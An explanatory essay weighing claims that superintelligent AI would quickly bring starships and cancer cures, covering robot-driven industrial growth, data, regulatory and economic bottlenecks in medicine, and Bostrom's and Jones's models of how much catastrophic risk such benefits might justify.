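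Proponents argue that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing the most informative experiments, reuse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. They also point out that a century of progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply it even if medicine and particle physics made no progress.

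That last point makes their forecast more likely to be right but weakens the case for starships, since the average could rise tenfold with no progress in spacecraft. Even if spacecraft kept pace with the average, a century of progress in a decade would bring only what engineers would otherwise have built by about the 2130s. The equation cannot show whether that would include a ship that travels near light speed.

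### Robots that build robots

A starship design is of little use without the industry to build it. At present, factories need workers, so adding machines eventually stops raising output if there aren't enough people to run them. If AI and skilful robots could replace nearly all workers, robots could mine the materials, build the factories and assemble more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the resulting growth an *industrial explosion*. Altman describes the same loop in *The Gentle Singularity*. People would build the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", and those robots would then run the supply chain that makes the rest.

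MacAskill and Moorhouse make two estimates of how fast this could go. One is based on construction times. A modern factory or power station takes about one to three years to build, and Tesla finished its car factory in Shanghai in ten months. If a set of automated factories could build an equal set in two years, but only three quarters of them were used to build factories, their number would double about every 2.5 years.

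The other estimate is based on how quickly a robot would earn back its price. A humanoid robot costs about $100,000. If it could replace a worker who earns $50,000 a year and work five times the hours, it would do $250,000 worth of work a year. After $25,000 a year for electricity, repairs and other costs, it would pay for itself in under six months. Owners who spent all their returns on more robots could double the number they own in that time.

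| Time for industry to double | Growth after 2 years | Growth after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 1.7 times | 16 times |
| 6 months | 16 times | About 1 million times |

At the slower rate, industry would not double within Cotra's year or two. For her forecast to hold, industry would have to grow at closer to the faster rate, or the spacecraft would have to take very little industry to build. The faster rate rests on shaky assumptions. Robots would have to match human workers, but MacAskill and Moorhouse describe today's general-purpose robots as about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person. Each robot's work would also earn less as the number of robots grew. A six-month payback could set off a rush of investment, but someone would still have to build the mines and power stations that supply the robot factories.

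MacAskill and Moorhouse think growth could eventually become faster still. They note that fruit flies, which have brains, digestion and limbs, can double their total mass in under a week. Energy would not limit this growth soon. People use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and could get 100 times as much by capturing the light that falls on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts. MacAskill and Moorhouse take interstellar settlement seriously enough to suggest that countries agree, at least for a while, not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system.

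### Why the forecasters do not converge

Estimates of AI's effect on economic growth range from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to growth of more than 1,000% a year. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra attributes the gap to two different readings of history.

People who expect slow change look at the last 100 to 150 years, when the richest economies grew by about 2% a year. Electricity, television and computers transformed daily life, but none of them pushed growth visibly above that trend. They see AI as the next invention that keeps growth at 2%. They also know that projects nearly always run into unforeseen delays.

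People who expect fast change point out that economic growth has accelerated over the last 10,000 years. It was perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, so today's 2% is already very fast by historical standards. They explain the acceleration by a loop in which more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. Birth rates no longer rise with the food supply, but AI and robots that could make more AI and robots would restore the loop.

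Each camp also has a reason to discount the other's arguments. The slow camp has heard people predict a revolution with every new technology. Many of the bottlenecks raised against the fast camp are vague, and it thinks the specific ones might keep growth below 1,000% but not hold it to 2%. Cotra, who leans towards the fast side, admits that her account may not be balanced.

No economy has ever had machines that replace all workers. The record the slow camp cites is therefore better evidence about tools that help workers than about such machines, and the fast camp has no example of them producing explosive growth.

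### How much research AI already does

By late 2026 the leading developers were publishing their own measurements of automated research. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. If Claude did its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast, which is less striking than how quickly the share rose.

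OpenAI announced in a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The system handles well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

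Outside tests give reasons for caution about such reports. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade experienced programmers to use AI tools on each task. The programmers worked more slowly with the tools but believed they had worked faster. Cotra did not expect that result to last, and the tools have improved greatly since. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave newer agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that the agents were worse at judging what makes good research than at carrying it out.

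AI has had its clearest success in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that results without these proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Altman had predicted in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would bring systems capable of "novel insights", and the manuscripts support his prediction to the extent that their results are correct.

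Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a model can try thousands of proofs and check them in Lean using only computing power. An engineer testing an engine has to make the parts, run it and, if it breaks, find out why. The cause may be something nobody thought to include in the simulation, like the rubber gasket that delayed Rodriques's laboratory for six months.

If a starship engine needs 20 prototypes, each building on the last, and each takes three months to build and test, the work takes five years even if AI designs every prototype instantly. Engineers could shorten this by testing many versions at once or using better simulations, but the mathematical results provide no evidence about by how much. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect mathematics and computer science to accelerate more than fields with slow or expensive experiments.

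### How hard is a starship to build?

Denain and Ho work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and published their essay in its newsletter in July 2026. They find it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated AI research. But Cotra's forecast also assumes that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main obstacle to building starships, and almost nobody has checked this. Denain and Ho argue that people have thought a lot about how good AI might get but very little about how hard particular technologies are to develop, which they call the missing half of the debate.

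Forecasts of economic growth do not fill the gap. Even if they knew that AI had made the world economy 100 times larger, they could not tell from that alone whether people had spread to the stars. They also consider the fruit flies weak evidence. The flies prove that something physical can double within days, but robots may not be able to.

Denain and Ho propose a remedy in three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it precisely. Their example is a self-replicating probe whose copies leave for other stars at a large fraction of the speed of light.
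2. State what AI is available, including how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control. One could assume, for example, that each can do the job of a remote human worker and needs a single H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.
3. Estimate how long these workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

The closest existing work to this is *exploratory engineering*, which uses known physics to find out whether a future technology could be built, and how. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg studied self-replicating probes in this way, but such studies do not normally specify how many AIs would do the work or how capable they would be. Denain and Ho know of only one public study that does something like this. In it, Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could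 double within weeks. That result supports the idea of an industrial explosion, but building a starship requires much more than electricity.

Another objection is that the future is too uncertain for such studies to be useful. Denain and Ho reply with two successes. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels, but not gunpowder, could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel. The writer Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites above the equator could relay signals around the world about 19 years before satellites did so. Denain and Ho admit that they picked favorable examples, and that the failures might give a gloomier picture. Both examples also show the method's limits. Tsiolkovsky was right about what was possible, but he could not calculate from his equation how many decades of building and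 testing lay ahead. A study that specifies the AI workforce would also have to estimate that time, which is harder.

Some people also object that nobody can model superintelligence, any more than a beginner at chess can predict a grandmaster's moves. Denain and Ho suggest starting with something easier to picture, a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If those AIs could build a given technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If they couldn't, a superintelligence still might, by finding a route that human experts would miss. But Cotra's forecast would then depend on AI doing something that a billion of the best human experts could not.

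## The case that medicine is short of data and good institutions, not intelligence

Denain and Ho complain that almost nobody has worked out how hard a starship would be to build, but doctors, chemists and drug companies have spent decades studying why new treatments arrive so slowly. Many of them put little of the blame on a shortage of clever people. If they are right, millions of virtual biologists would spend much of their time waiting for data, approval and money.

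### Javorsky's diagnosis

Emilia Javorsky (2026) argues in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* that medicine lacks good data on human biology, rules that suit modern drugs, and financial rewards for curing people, and that superintelligence would not supply any of these. Javorsky is a doctor who has run clinical trials and co-founded medical start-ups. She now works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so she has a stake in this argument, as the AI companies do.

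She first argues that medical knowledge has already grown enormously without a matching rise in cures. She cites estimates that its doubling time fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020. Over the same decades, she says, cancer death rates and the number of new drugs approved each year barely changed. She adds that the world already has more brilliant scientists than its laboratories can equip.

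These figures are weaker than they look. The 73-day figure comes from a 2011 projection and, taken literally, means that medical knowledge grows 32-fold every year. Cancer death rates did fall, by about a third in the United States between 1991 and 2022. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now approves around 50 new drugs a year, about twice as many as in the 2000s. The start-up Markov Bio makes the claim more carefully, arguing that approvals have reached a record but medical progress has not sped up nearly as much as basic research.

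An optimist can also reply that more papers and graduates are not the same as more intelligence. No scientist can read everything, and Amodei thinks a tiny number of exceptional people make most of the big discoveries. This is a fair answer to Javorsky's history, because nobody has yet tried adding minds far better than the best human ones, but it does not show that a lack of intelligence is holding medicine back.

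### Why AlphaFold worked

Both sides cite AlphaFold. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast interview *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, Javorsky calls it a "data story" as much as an AI story. In 1971 the Brookhaven laboratory in New York State founded a public databank of protein structures. Biologists around the world added to it in a standard format for five decades, and it held about 170,000 structures when DeepMind trained AlphaFold. The task was also well defined, because every answer was a three-dimensional shape. Researchers could check predictions through a contest, held since 1994, in which teams predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. According to Cancer Research UK's *Has AI solved drug discovery?* (2026), AlphaFold has doubled the number of proteins that drug designers can target, but only because of the experiments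 behind the databank.

Cancer has no such databank. The right treatment could be a pill, a vaccine or a living cell, and doctors have to treat patients and wait to find out whether it works. Trey Ideker, who studies cancer at the University of California, San Diego, told Fortune (2025) that chatbots had the internet to learn from and self-driving cars had millions of hours on the road, while cancer researchers had only the data hospitals were able and willing to share.

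Some of the missing data is hard to collect. If a tumour stops responding to a drug, doctors can take a biopsy, but Transformer points out that a biopsy captures only some of the tumour's cells at one moment. The cells carry different mutations and keep evolving. Measuring what is inside a cell normally kills it, so researchers cannot see what that cell would have done next. They can watch cells grow in a dish, but a dish has no immune system, blood supply or other organs.

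Javorsky also argues that AI cannot get around the lack of data by calculating from the laws of physics. She says that simulating one person for a week would take the age of the universe, even with graphics chips covering the whole Earth. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because AlphaFold learned patterns instead of simulating proteins atom by atom. Time's *How AI Can Beat Cancer* (2026) argues that AI could do the same for DNA and cancer biology. But AI needs examples to learn patterns, so the shortage of data still matters.

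The optimists' best reply is that AI could invent better ways to measure. Amodei counts measuring tools among the most important discoveries in biology, and recent advances support him. In 2022 researchers in Switzerland drew a little fluid out of living cells to read which genes were active, without killing the cells. Doctors can now follow some tumours without repeated surgery by testing the blood for DNA that the tumours shed. Ingenuity can therefore reduce the need for destructive measurement.

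But better instruments would not remove the wait. With enough money, researchers could follow 10,000 patients at different stages of a disease for a year and learn a great deal about how tumours usually develop. They still would not know how tumours behave five years after a new treatment, because no patient would have received it that long ago.

Javorsky also thinks it is a bad sign that cancer looks more complicated each time scientists examine it more closely. A standard list of the disease's "hallmarks", the abilities that cells acquire as they become cancerous, grew from six in 2000 to 14 in 2022. But researchers can also find targets for treatment in that complexity. *Cancer has a surprising amount of detail* recounts the discovery in 1960 of an abnormal chromosome in patients with one type of leukaemia. Scientists later found that the chromosome produces a faulty protein. Imatinib,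 a drug that blocks the protein, now gives most of these patients a nearly normal lifespan.

### What old records can and cannot supply

Hospitals and laboratories have collected data for decades, and optimists hope AI can find what people missed in it. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist whom Transformer quotes, agrees that researchers have piles of data, but says nobody knows how to clean it up and categorise it, and "we don't even know if it can be". Many scientists wrote their measurements in paper notebooks and left out details that later turned out to matter. Javorsky says American hospitals designed their electronic records mainly for billing.

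Even tidy results can be hard to combine. Bender and Cortes-Ciriano (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, warn against separating data from the hypothesis and method behind it. A photograph of a cat shows a cat no matter who took it, but two laboratories can disagree on whether a molecule kills cells because they used different doses or types of cell.

Many published results are also wrong. Javorsky says up to 70% of biomedical findings fail when other scientists repeat the work. Estimates vary widely, and one of the best-known in cancer research is higher. In 2012 a former head of cancer research at the drug company Amgen reported that its scientists had tried to confirm 53 landmark studies and succeeded with six. An AI that learned biology from the literature would learn these mistakes too.

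An Alzheimer's study partly answers this argument, because it suggests that old data can still contain valuable findings. Researchers at the University of Cambridge used an AI model to reanalyse a finished drug trial, dividing the patients into those likely to decline slowly and those likely to decline quickly. The drug had failed overall, but it seemed to have slowed the decline of the first group. However, this trial's patient records were careful, unlike most old records. The result also needs to be confirmed in a new trial, because dividing patients into groups after a trial often produces differences that are due to chance.

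### Why laboratory robots struggle

If the data does not exist, somebody has to produce it. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the ageing company NewLimit, told Transformer that industrial robots are still poor at biology. A robot in a car factory repeats programmed movements, while a biologist constantly makes small decisions from faint signals, such as the slight resistance of an electrode in the wrong place, and may have to hold a wriggling newborn mouse. Kimmel thinks superintelligence would help, but he says nobody can yet build anything like a human hand. Transformer estimates that machines that can do this work are years, if not decades, away.

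Robots can run experiments without hands if scientists design the experiments for them. Some laboratories already have machines that test hundreds of tissue samples in parallel. Gordian Biotechnology tests many gene therapies at once in different cells of a single animal, which leaves fewer animals to handle. These methods answer much of Kimmel's point for work on cells, but much less of it for surgery and animal care. Robotics is not a permanent limit, but if it takes decades to improve, it will still be one after the ten years in which Amodei expects a century of progress.

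### Cures that work only in mice

Javorsky points out that scientists are very good at curing cancer in mice, but most of those treatments then fail in people. The mice are usually young and genetically almost identical, and they break down drugs differently than people do. Researchers often implant human tumour cells in mice with disabled immune systems and treat the tumour within weeks. A patient's tumour may have evolved for years alongside a working immune system.

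Javorsky puts the failure rate at 97% but gives no source. A 2019 analysis by Chi Heem Wong, Kien Wei Siah and Andrew Lo found that 96.6% of cancer drugs that entered human trials never won approval. Across all diseases, about 14% of drugs won approval, the figure that Washington University in St. Louis' *A.I. for Drug Discovery* quotes. But drugs drop out of trials for many reasons, including financial ones, so these figures don't measure how often results in mice fail to hold in humans.

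In 2024, Benjamin Ineichen and colleagues traced 367 treatments tested in animals. Half went on to some kind of study in people, 40% reached a randomised trial and only 5% won approval. Yet when a treatment had helped animals, studies in people agreed a surprisingly high 86% of the time. The researchers suspected that badly designed animal experiments and early human trials explained part of the gap between that figure and the 5% approved. Better experiments might therefore save some of the drugs that now fail, even without better animal models.

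AI could help most by predicting which drugs will fail in people before anyone takes them. But Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* points out that AI must first learn from detailed human data, especially from small early trials, and that scientists have too little of it. More early trials could supply that data, but patients and doctors would have to take part in them.

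### Eroom's law

Drug research has become less productive even as its tools have improved. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and his co-authors found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States for every billion dollars the industry spent on research, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall in total. They called this *Eroom's law*, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law is the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

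The fall happened while the science improved spectacularly. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster from the 1970s onwards, and new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many molecules a year. Scannell and his co-authors proposed four main causes:

- *The "better than the Beatles" problem.* A new drug has to beat every good old one, and many of those are now cheap. Songwriters would face the same difficulty if everyone could have the Beatles' records for free and never tired of them.
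- *The cautious regulator.* Each safety scandal leads to stricter rules, and regulators rarely relax them afterwards.
- *Throwing money at it.* Companies hired more people and spent more because they assumed that this would bring in more drugs.
- *Faith in brute force.* Companies moved towards testing huge numbers of molecules against a single protein, and overestimated how often a hit would turn into a safe, effective medicine.

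In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Scannell and three colleagues reported that the decline had stopped around 2010 and that output per dollar had risen modestly since. This was partly because researchers had better genetic information about which proteins cause disease. A later analysis found that drugs aimed at targets with genetic evidence were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials as those without it.

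The recovery supports the optimists' case, because in this case knowing more did produce more drugs. They can also argue that most of the earlier tools only multiplied the number of candidates, while AI would choose better ones. Scannell's own work supports that argument. In 2016 he and Jim Bosley calculated that a small improvement in how well a laboratory test predicts results in patients can be worth more than testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules. Eroom's law is therefore strong evidence against AI that simply designs more molecules, but much weaker evidence against AI that predicts what happens in people. Nobody knows yet whether there is enough human data to build AI that can make those predictions.

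### Rules, profits and patients who cannot pay

Javorsky complains that the FDA still relies on a framework from 1962, which assumes one disease, one drug and one average result. If a drug halves deaths among 30% of patients and does nothing for the rest, average deaths fall by only 15%. Detecting this smaller effect would take roughly 11 times as many patients, so a trial might well miss it. But the FDA can already approve drugs for a subgroup, as it did in 1998 when it approved trastuzumab for breast cancers that make too much of a particular protein. AI may be good at finding such subgroups, so more intelligence would help directly here.

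It would help less with treatments that nobody profits from testing, and antibiotics are the standard example. Companies sell few new antibiotics because patients take them for a short time and doctors hold them in reserve to prevent resistance. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Broken Antibiotics Market Puts Cancer Treatments at Risk* warns that when companies leave the field, it harms cancer patients, who depend on antibiotics during treatment. Javorsky also mentions halicin, an antibiotic researchers found with AI in 2020, and says economics rather than science has kept it from patients. Her own warning about mice applies here, since the original evidence for halicin came from mice and from bacteria in dishes.

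Marcus, in *F Cancer*, repeats her example of tanespimycin, a cancer drug that its developers abandoned for economic reasons. Companies have even less reason to test old, cheap drugs, because a company that pays for a trial cannot stop its rivals from selling the same pill. ProPublica's *Where Are the Low-Cost Cancer Treatments?* described a researcher who struggled for years to raise money to test aspirin against breast cancer. Public funders eventually paid for a trial with more than 3,000 patients, which showed no benefit in 2024. In a Nordic trial reported in 2025, aspirin roughly halved the recurrence of bowel cancers with certain mutations. Public money can clearly fund trials that companies won't, though only some of the neglected drugs will turn out to work.

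A treatment also has to reach people. CAR-T therapy costs more than $400,000 in the United States, according to Javorsky, largely because each patient needs a separate batch of cells. But price is not the only barrier. A vaccine that prevents most cases of cervical cancer has existed since 2006, and the poorest countries can get it for about $3 to $5 a dose. Yet the disease killed about 350,000 women in 2022, nearly all of them in poorer countries.

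Some AI optimists accept much of this. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, argue that the main problem is a world economy too small to support transformative medicine. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work in general with AI, and they expect the resulting growth to do more for health than medical AI would. That growth could pay for trials, laboratories and expensive cell therapies. But a government or charity would still have to pay for people who cannot afford treatment, and the cervical cancer vaccine shows that even a very cheap product can fail to reach them.

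### Which steps AI speeds up

Dave Ricks of Eli Lilly has more reason than most to want AI to work, since his company uses AlphaFold and has a partnership with Google DeepMind. *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he thinks language models are "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry because they learned from human language. He said that predicting a protein's structure is perhaps one of a thousand kinds of problem in drug discovery. He expects progress to come from many narrow models, each with its own specialised data.

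His remark about language models describes the systems of early 2026, and this kind of criticism goes out of date quickly. A more capable general AI might also build and run the narrow models he wants, though it would still need the specialised data.

Jacob Trefethen, who funds medical research at Open Philanthropy, and the science writer Saloni Dattani go through drug development step by step on their podcast, *Hard Drugs*. They are most hopeful about discovery. One reason, which many sceptics overlook, is that people can find a drug without understanding the disease. In the 1960s and 1970s the Chinese scientist Tu Youyou searched more than 2,000 traditional recipes for a malaria treatment. She narrowed them to a few hundred, tested dozens and isolated artemisinin, now a standard treatment. Trefethen sees no reason why a language model that had read the old texts could not have suggested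 where to look.

Their example of a schizophrenia drug supports the case for intelligence even better. In the 1990s researchers tested xanomeline on people with Alzheimer's disease and noticed that it reduced hallucinations, but it also caused vomiting and stomach pain, so they shelved it. Years later, others realised they could add a second drug, trospium, which blocks xanomeline's effects in the gut and hardly enters the brain. The FDA approved the combination in 2024. Trospium was already an established bladder medicine, so for years the main thing missing was the idea of combining the two. An AI that had read the research on both drugs might have proposed it much sooner, although companies would still have had to run the trials.

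Trefethen is particularly optimistic about new uses for simple pills like these, because manufacturers already know how to make them cheaply. He worries more about antibodies, gene editing and transplants, which are harder to deliver to everyone who needs them. Dattani sees rare diseases, which often have a single cause, as promising targets, but says scientists first have to collect genetic data from patients.

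A good idea can save less time in the later steps. Trefethen says many practising scientists see the main obstacles as side effects, expensive trials, manufacturing new kinds of treatment, and health systems that fail to deliver them. AI can already help to predict which compounds will be toxic, because chemists have large libraries of drugs with known effects in people. For most of the other problems, AI can reduce the work but cannot supply the factories, clinics or volunteers.

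### What money and reform could change

*The Roadmap Forward*, a plan that accompanies Javorsky's essay, proposes remedies for many of these obstacles. Most of the remedies need funding or political decisions more than new science.

| Obstacle | Proposed remedy | What the remedy leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered and unreliable data | A national cancer database, electronic laboratory notebooks and rewards for publishing failures | Measurements that nobody took in the past |
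| Misleading animal tests | Miniature organs grown from human cells, and tiny first doses in volunteers | Effects that appear only in a whole person at full dose |
| Unprofitable treatments | Public and charitable trials, and payment for cures instead of doses | The cost, which someone still has to pay |
| Slow results | Early signs that reliably predict survival | At least one full course of the disease, to prove that the signs work |

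Britain has shown that the first remedy is practical. The UK Biobank project has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years, with scans and thousands of measurements, and researchers have used its data to train AI to spot diseases early. Money can make such a project larger, but it can't shorten the years needed to follow participants as they age.

The limit in the last row, on surrogate endpoints, is the hardest to overcome. Researchers can check a new surrogate endpoint years faster if earlier studies stored the right blood or tissue samples, but otherwise they have to wait.

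The number of patients is another limit, because some side effects are rare. Doctors have to treat about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. Regulators could let them do much of this after approval, which would get the drug to patients sooner but expose those patients to more of the risk.

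## The case for accepting danger to get the cures sooner

Patients die while researchers run trials and companies build factories, so a treatment that arrives even a few years earlier can save many lives. If AI would bring treatments forward, slowing it down would also lead to deaths. Some writers think that preventing so many deaths would justify accepting a serious risk of catastrophe.

In their blog post *The costs of caution* (2023), Cotra and Piper describe the harm of delaying AI in full, though they favor delay. Piper is a journalist, and Cotra is the researcher who expects near-light-speed spacecraft soon after superhuman AI. They were answering a man who had asked supporters of a moratorium on AI to think of people with terminal illnesses, who could not wait. They write that about 150,000 people die each day and that sufficiently advanced medicine could, in some sense, prevent nearly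 all of those deaths. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and AI might add hundreds of millions of better ones. Cotra and Piper argue that if people would otherwise have cured cancer in 2200, such AI would have a good chance of curing it within years of arriving.

A defender of the post argued that if the AI arrives in 2035, the cure might come in 2040, even after years of trials and manufacturing. At the 2022 rate of 9.7 million cancer deaths a year, a cure in 2040 instead of 2200 would prevent about 1.6 billion deaths. The true number would be lower, because ordinary research would presumably have cut the death rate long before 2200.

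The post also mentions grandparents in their nineties, whose best hope of living more than a few years longer might be faster AI. It still favours going slowly, because people might never recover from a catastrophe. Judging that position requires comparing the lives lost by waiting with the lives at risk from hurrying.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom (2026) makes this comparison with numbers in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. His conclusion surprised many readers because he had spent years warning that AI might cause human extinction.

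Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. A patient with severe heart disease may live for some months without an operation, but the danger builds up day by day. The operation could kill him at once or give him many more healthy years. Bostrom argues that people alive today are in a similar position, because 170,000 of them die every day and the rest will die within decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

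He takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. In 2003, he argued that on an *impersonal* view, which also counts people who might exist later, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

His simplest model offers two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never to launch it. A launch either kills everyone immediately or succeeds. It raises average life expectancy if the risk of death is below the *break-even risk*:

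break-even risk = 1 − *L*₀ ÷ *L*₁

Here *L*₀ is the number of years the average person has left without superintelligence, and *L*₁ is the number after a successful launch. Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of just over 30.

For *L*₁, he assumes that superintelligence reverses ageing. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If that chance never rose with age, they would live another 1,400 years on average. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or 97%. A 3% chance of living another 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people have now. If superintelligence added only 20 years, *L*₁ would be 60 and the break-even risk would be 33%.

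The 97% figure is based on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year, which many people would not do. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Economists often model such preferences with a *discount rate*, which makes each year count a little less than the one before. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the break-even risk in his equations falls to 44%.

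### How much risk a cure for cancer would justify

The same formula can show how much danger a cure for cancer alone would justify. To estimate the years of life gained, demographers take a life table, which lists the chance of dying at each age, and recalculate it without cancer deaths. For rich countries, they have usually found a gain of about three years.

A rough check gives a similarly small figure. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, and cancer kills about 16% of them. If each person saved from cancer lived another 20 years, the average gain across the whole population would be about three years. The gain is small because most people who die of cancer are fairly old, and many of those who escaped it would die of heart disease, a stroke or dementia some years later.

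| What AI achieves | Average years gained | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| An end to cancer deaths, low estimate | 2 | 5% |
| An end to cancer deaths, central estimate | 3 | 7% |
| An end to cancer deaths, high estimate | 5 | 11% |
| Longer life without a reversal of ageing | 20 | 33% |
| A lifespan of 150 years | 80 | 67% |
| A reversal of ageing | 1,360 | 97% |

A cure for cancer would therefore justify a risk of about 7% at most, on a model that counts only years of life. The very high figures depend on reversing ageing, which is far more speculative than curing cancer. Amodei suggested the 150-year lifespan.

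Even 7% is probably too high. That figure is based on the assumption that nobody would ever cure cancer without superintelligence, but death rates are already falling. If doctors would have learned to save many of the same patients a few decades later, only the additional lives saved count as a benefit of AI. A 7% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people is also a large risk, equivalent to about 570 million expected deaths, as many as cancer causes in nearly 60 years.

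These are averages. A launch would expose everyone to the same danger, but some people have much more to gain from it than others. A cancer patient with one year to live, who would gain another 20, has a break-even risk of 95%. For a healthy 20-year-old with 60 years ahead, who might gain three years from the end of cancer, the break-even risk is about 5%.

### The best time to launch

Instead of launching advanced AI now or never, people could wait while researchers make it safer, as a heart patient might wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom therefore builds a second model, in which the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year and people keep dying at the normal rate until AI is launched.

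The best time to launch is when the benefit of another year of safety work no longer exceeds the harm from another year of deaths. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year. After about nine years, it is down to 32%. Another year would cut it by 1.6 percentage points, but 2.5% of people in the model would die during that year, each losing a 68% chance of a very long life. The benefit and harm of waiting are then roughly equal, so the model's optimal launch time has arrived.

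In symbols, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1 ÷ 40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1 ÷ 1,400) and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The table shows what this equation implies.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 50% | Best wait if risk starts at 80% | Risk at which waiting stops paying |
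|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years | 69% |
| 5% | None | 9 years | 18 years | 32% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

In the model, the best wait is short if safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. The longest waits come in between. When safety improves by only 1% a year, the best option in the model is to launch with a 69% chance that everyone dies (last column).

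The model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year regardless of age, which would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year. That is more than three times the 62 million implied by Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day. The death rate among people now alive starts much lower and rises as they get older. Accounting for this would generally make the best wait longer.

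Discounting and quality of life also change the best launch date. In the example with a 50% starting risk and a 5% yearly fall, a 3% discount rate lengthens the wait from nine years to about 15, because distant centuries of life count for less. If life after launch were also twice as good as life today, the wait would shrink to about six years. Once life after launch is attractive enough, making it a thousand times better barely changes the wait, because people mainly need to survive long enough to enjoy it.

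Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and do not know exactly what they will have to make safe. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work. He expects safety to improve very fast for weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and then more slowly as the easier problems run out. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to build the system, then wait a few months or years before using it widely. In some cases it is even worth hurrying to build the system so that the fast safety work begins sooner.

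He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that a ship should reach the harbour quickly and then dock carefully. Researchers would also test the system during the pause, launching early if it kept passing and continuing to work on it if it didn't. This helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

The advice assumes that access to the finished system will make safety work much faster, and that the developers will be able to stop once they have it. Nobody can check either assumption yet. Bostrom finds it most attractive for a leading developer to use up its head start on extra precautions, but says any current lead is only a few months. He also lists many ways a pause imposed by governments could go wrong. For example, development might move to less careful countries or into military programmes, or a temporary ban might become permanent.

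### Does greater wealth justify the risk?

Bostrom mostly counts years of life, while Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, begins with money in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He started with what SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, described as back-of-the-envelope maths. In one version of his problem, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a one-time chance of killing everyone. Jones works out how large that chance can be before society should reject AI.

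The risk of everyone dying that society should accept depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks. If each doubling of income makes people better off by the same amount, however rich they already are, society should accept a risk of up to 33%. If the benefit falls off faster, as Jones also considers, the acceptable risk drops to 2% or less. In one such case, doubling a person's income once provides half of all the benefit that unlimited wealth could ever bring, so the remaining gain is too small to justify a large risk.

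The results change when AI also saves lives. Jones finds that if AI halves death rates, even people who care little for extra wealth should accept a risk of about 25%, because they still want more years to enjoy what they have. For someone who cares only about survival, it makes no difference whether cancer or AI kills them, so a fall in one risk can make up for a rise in the other.

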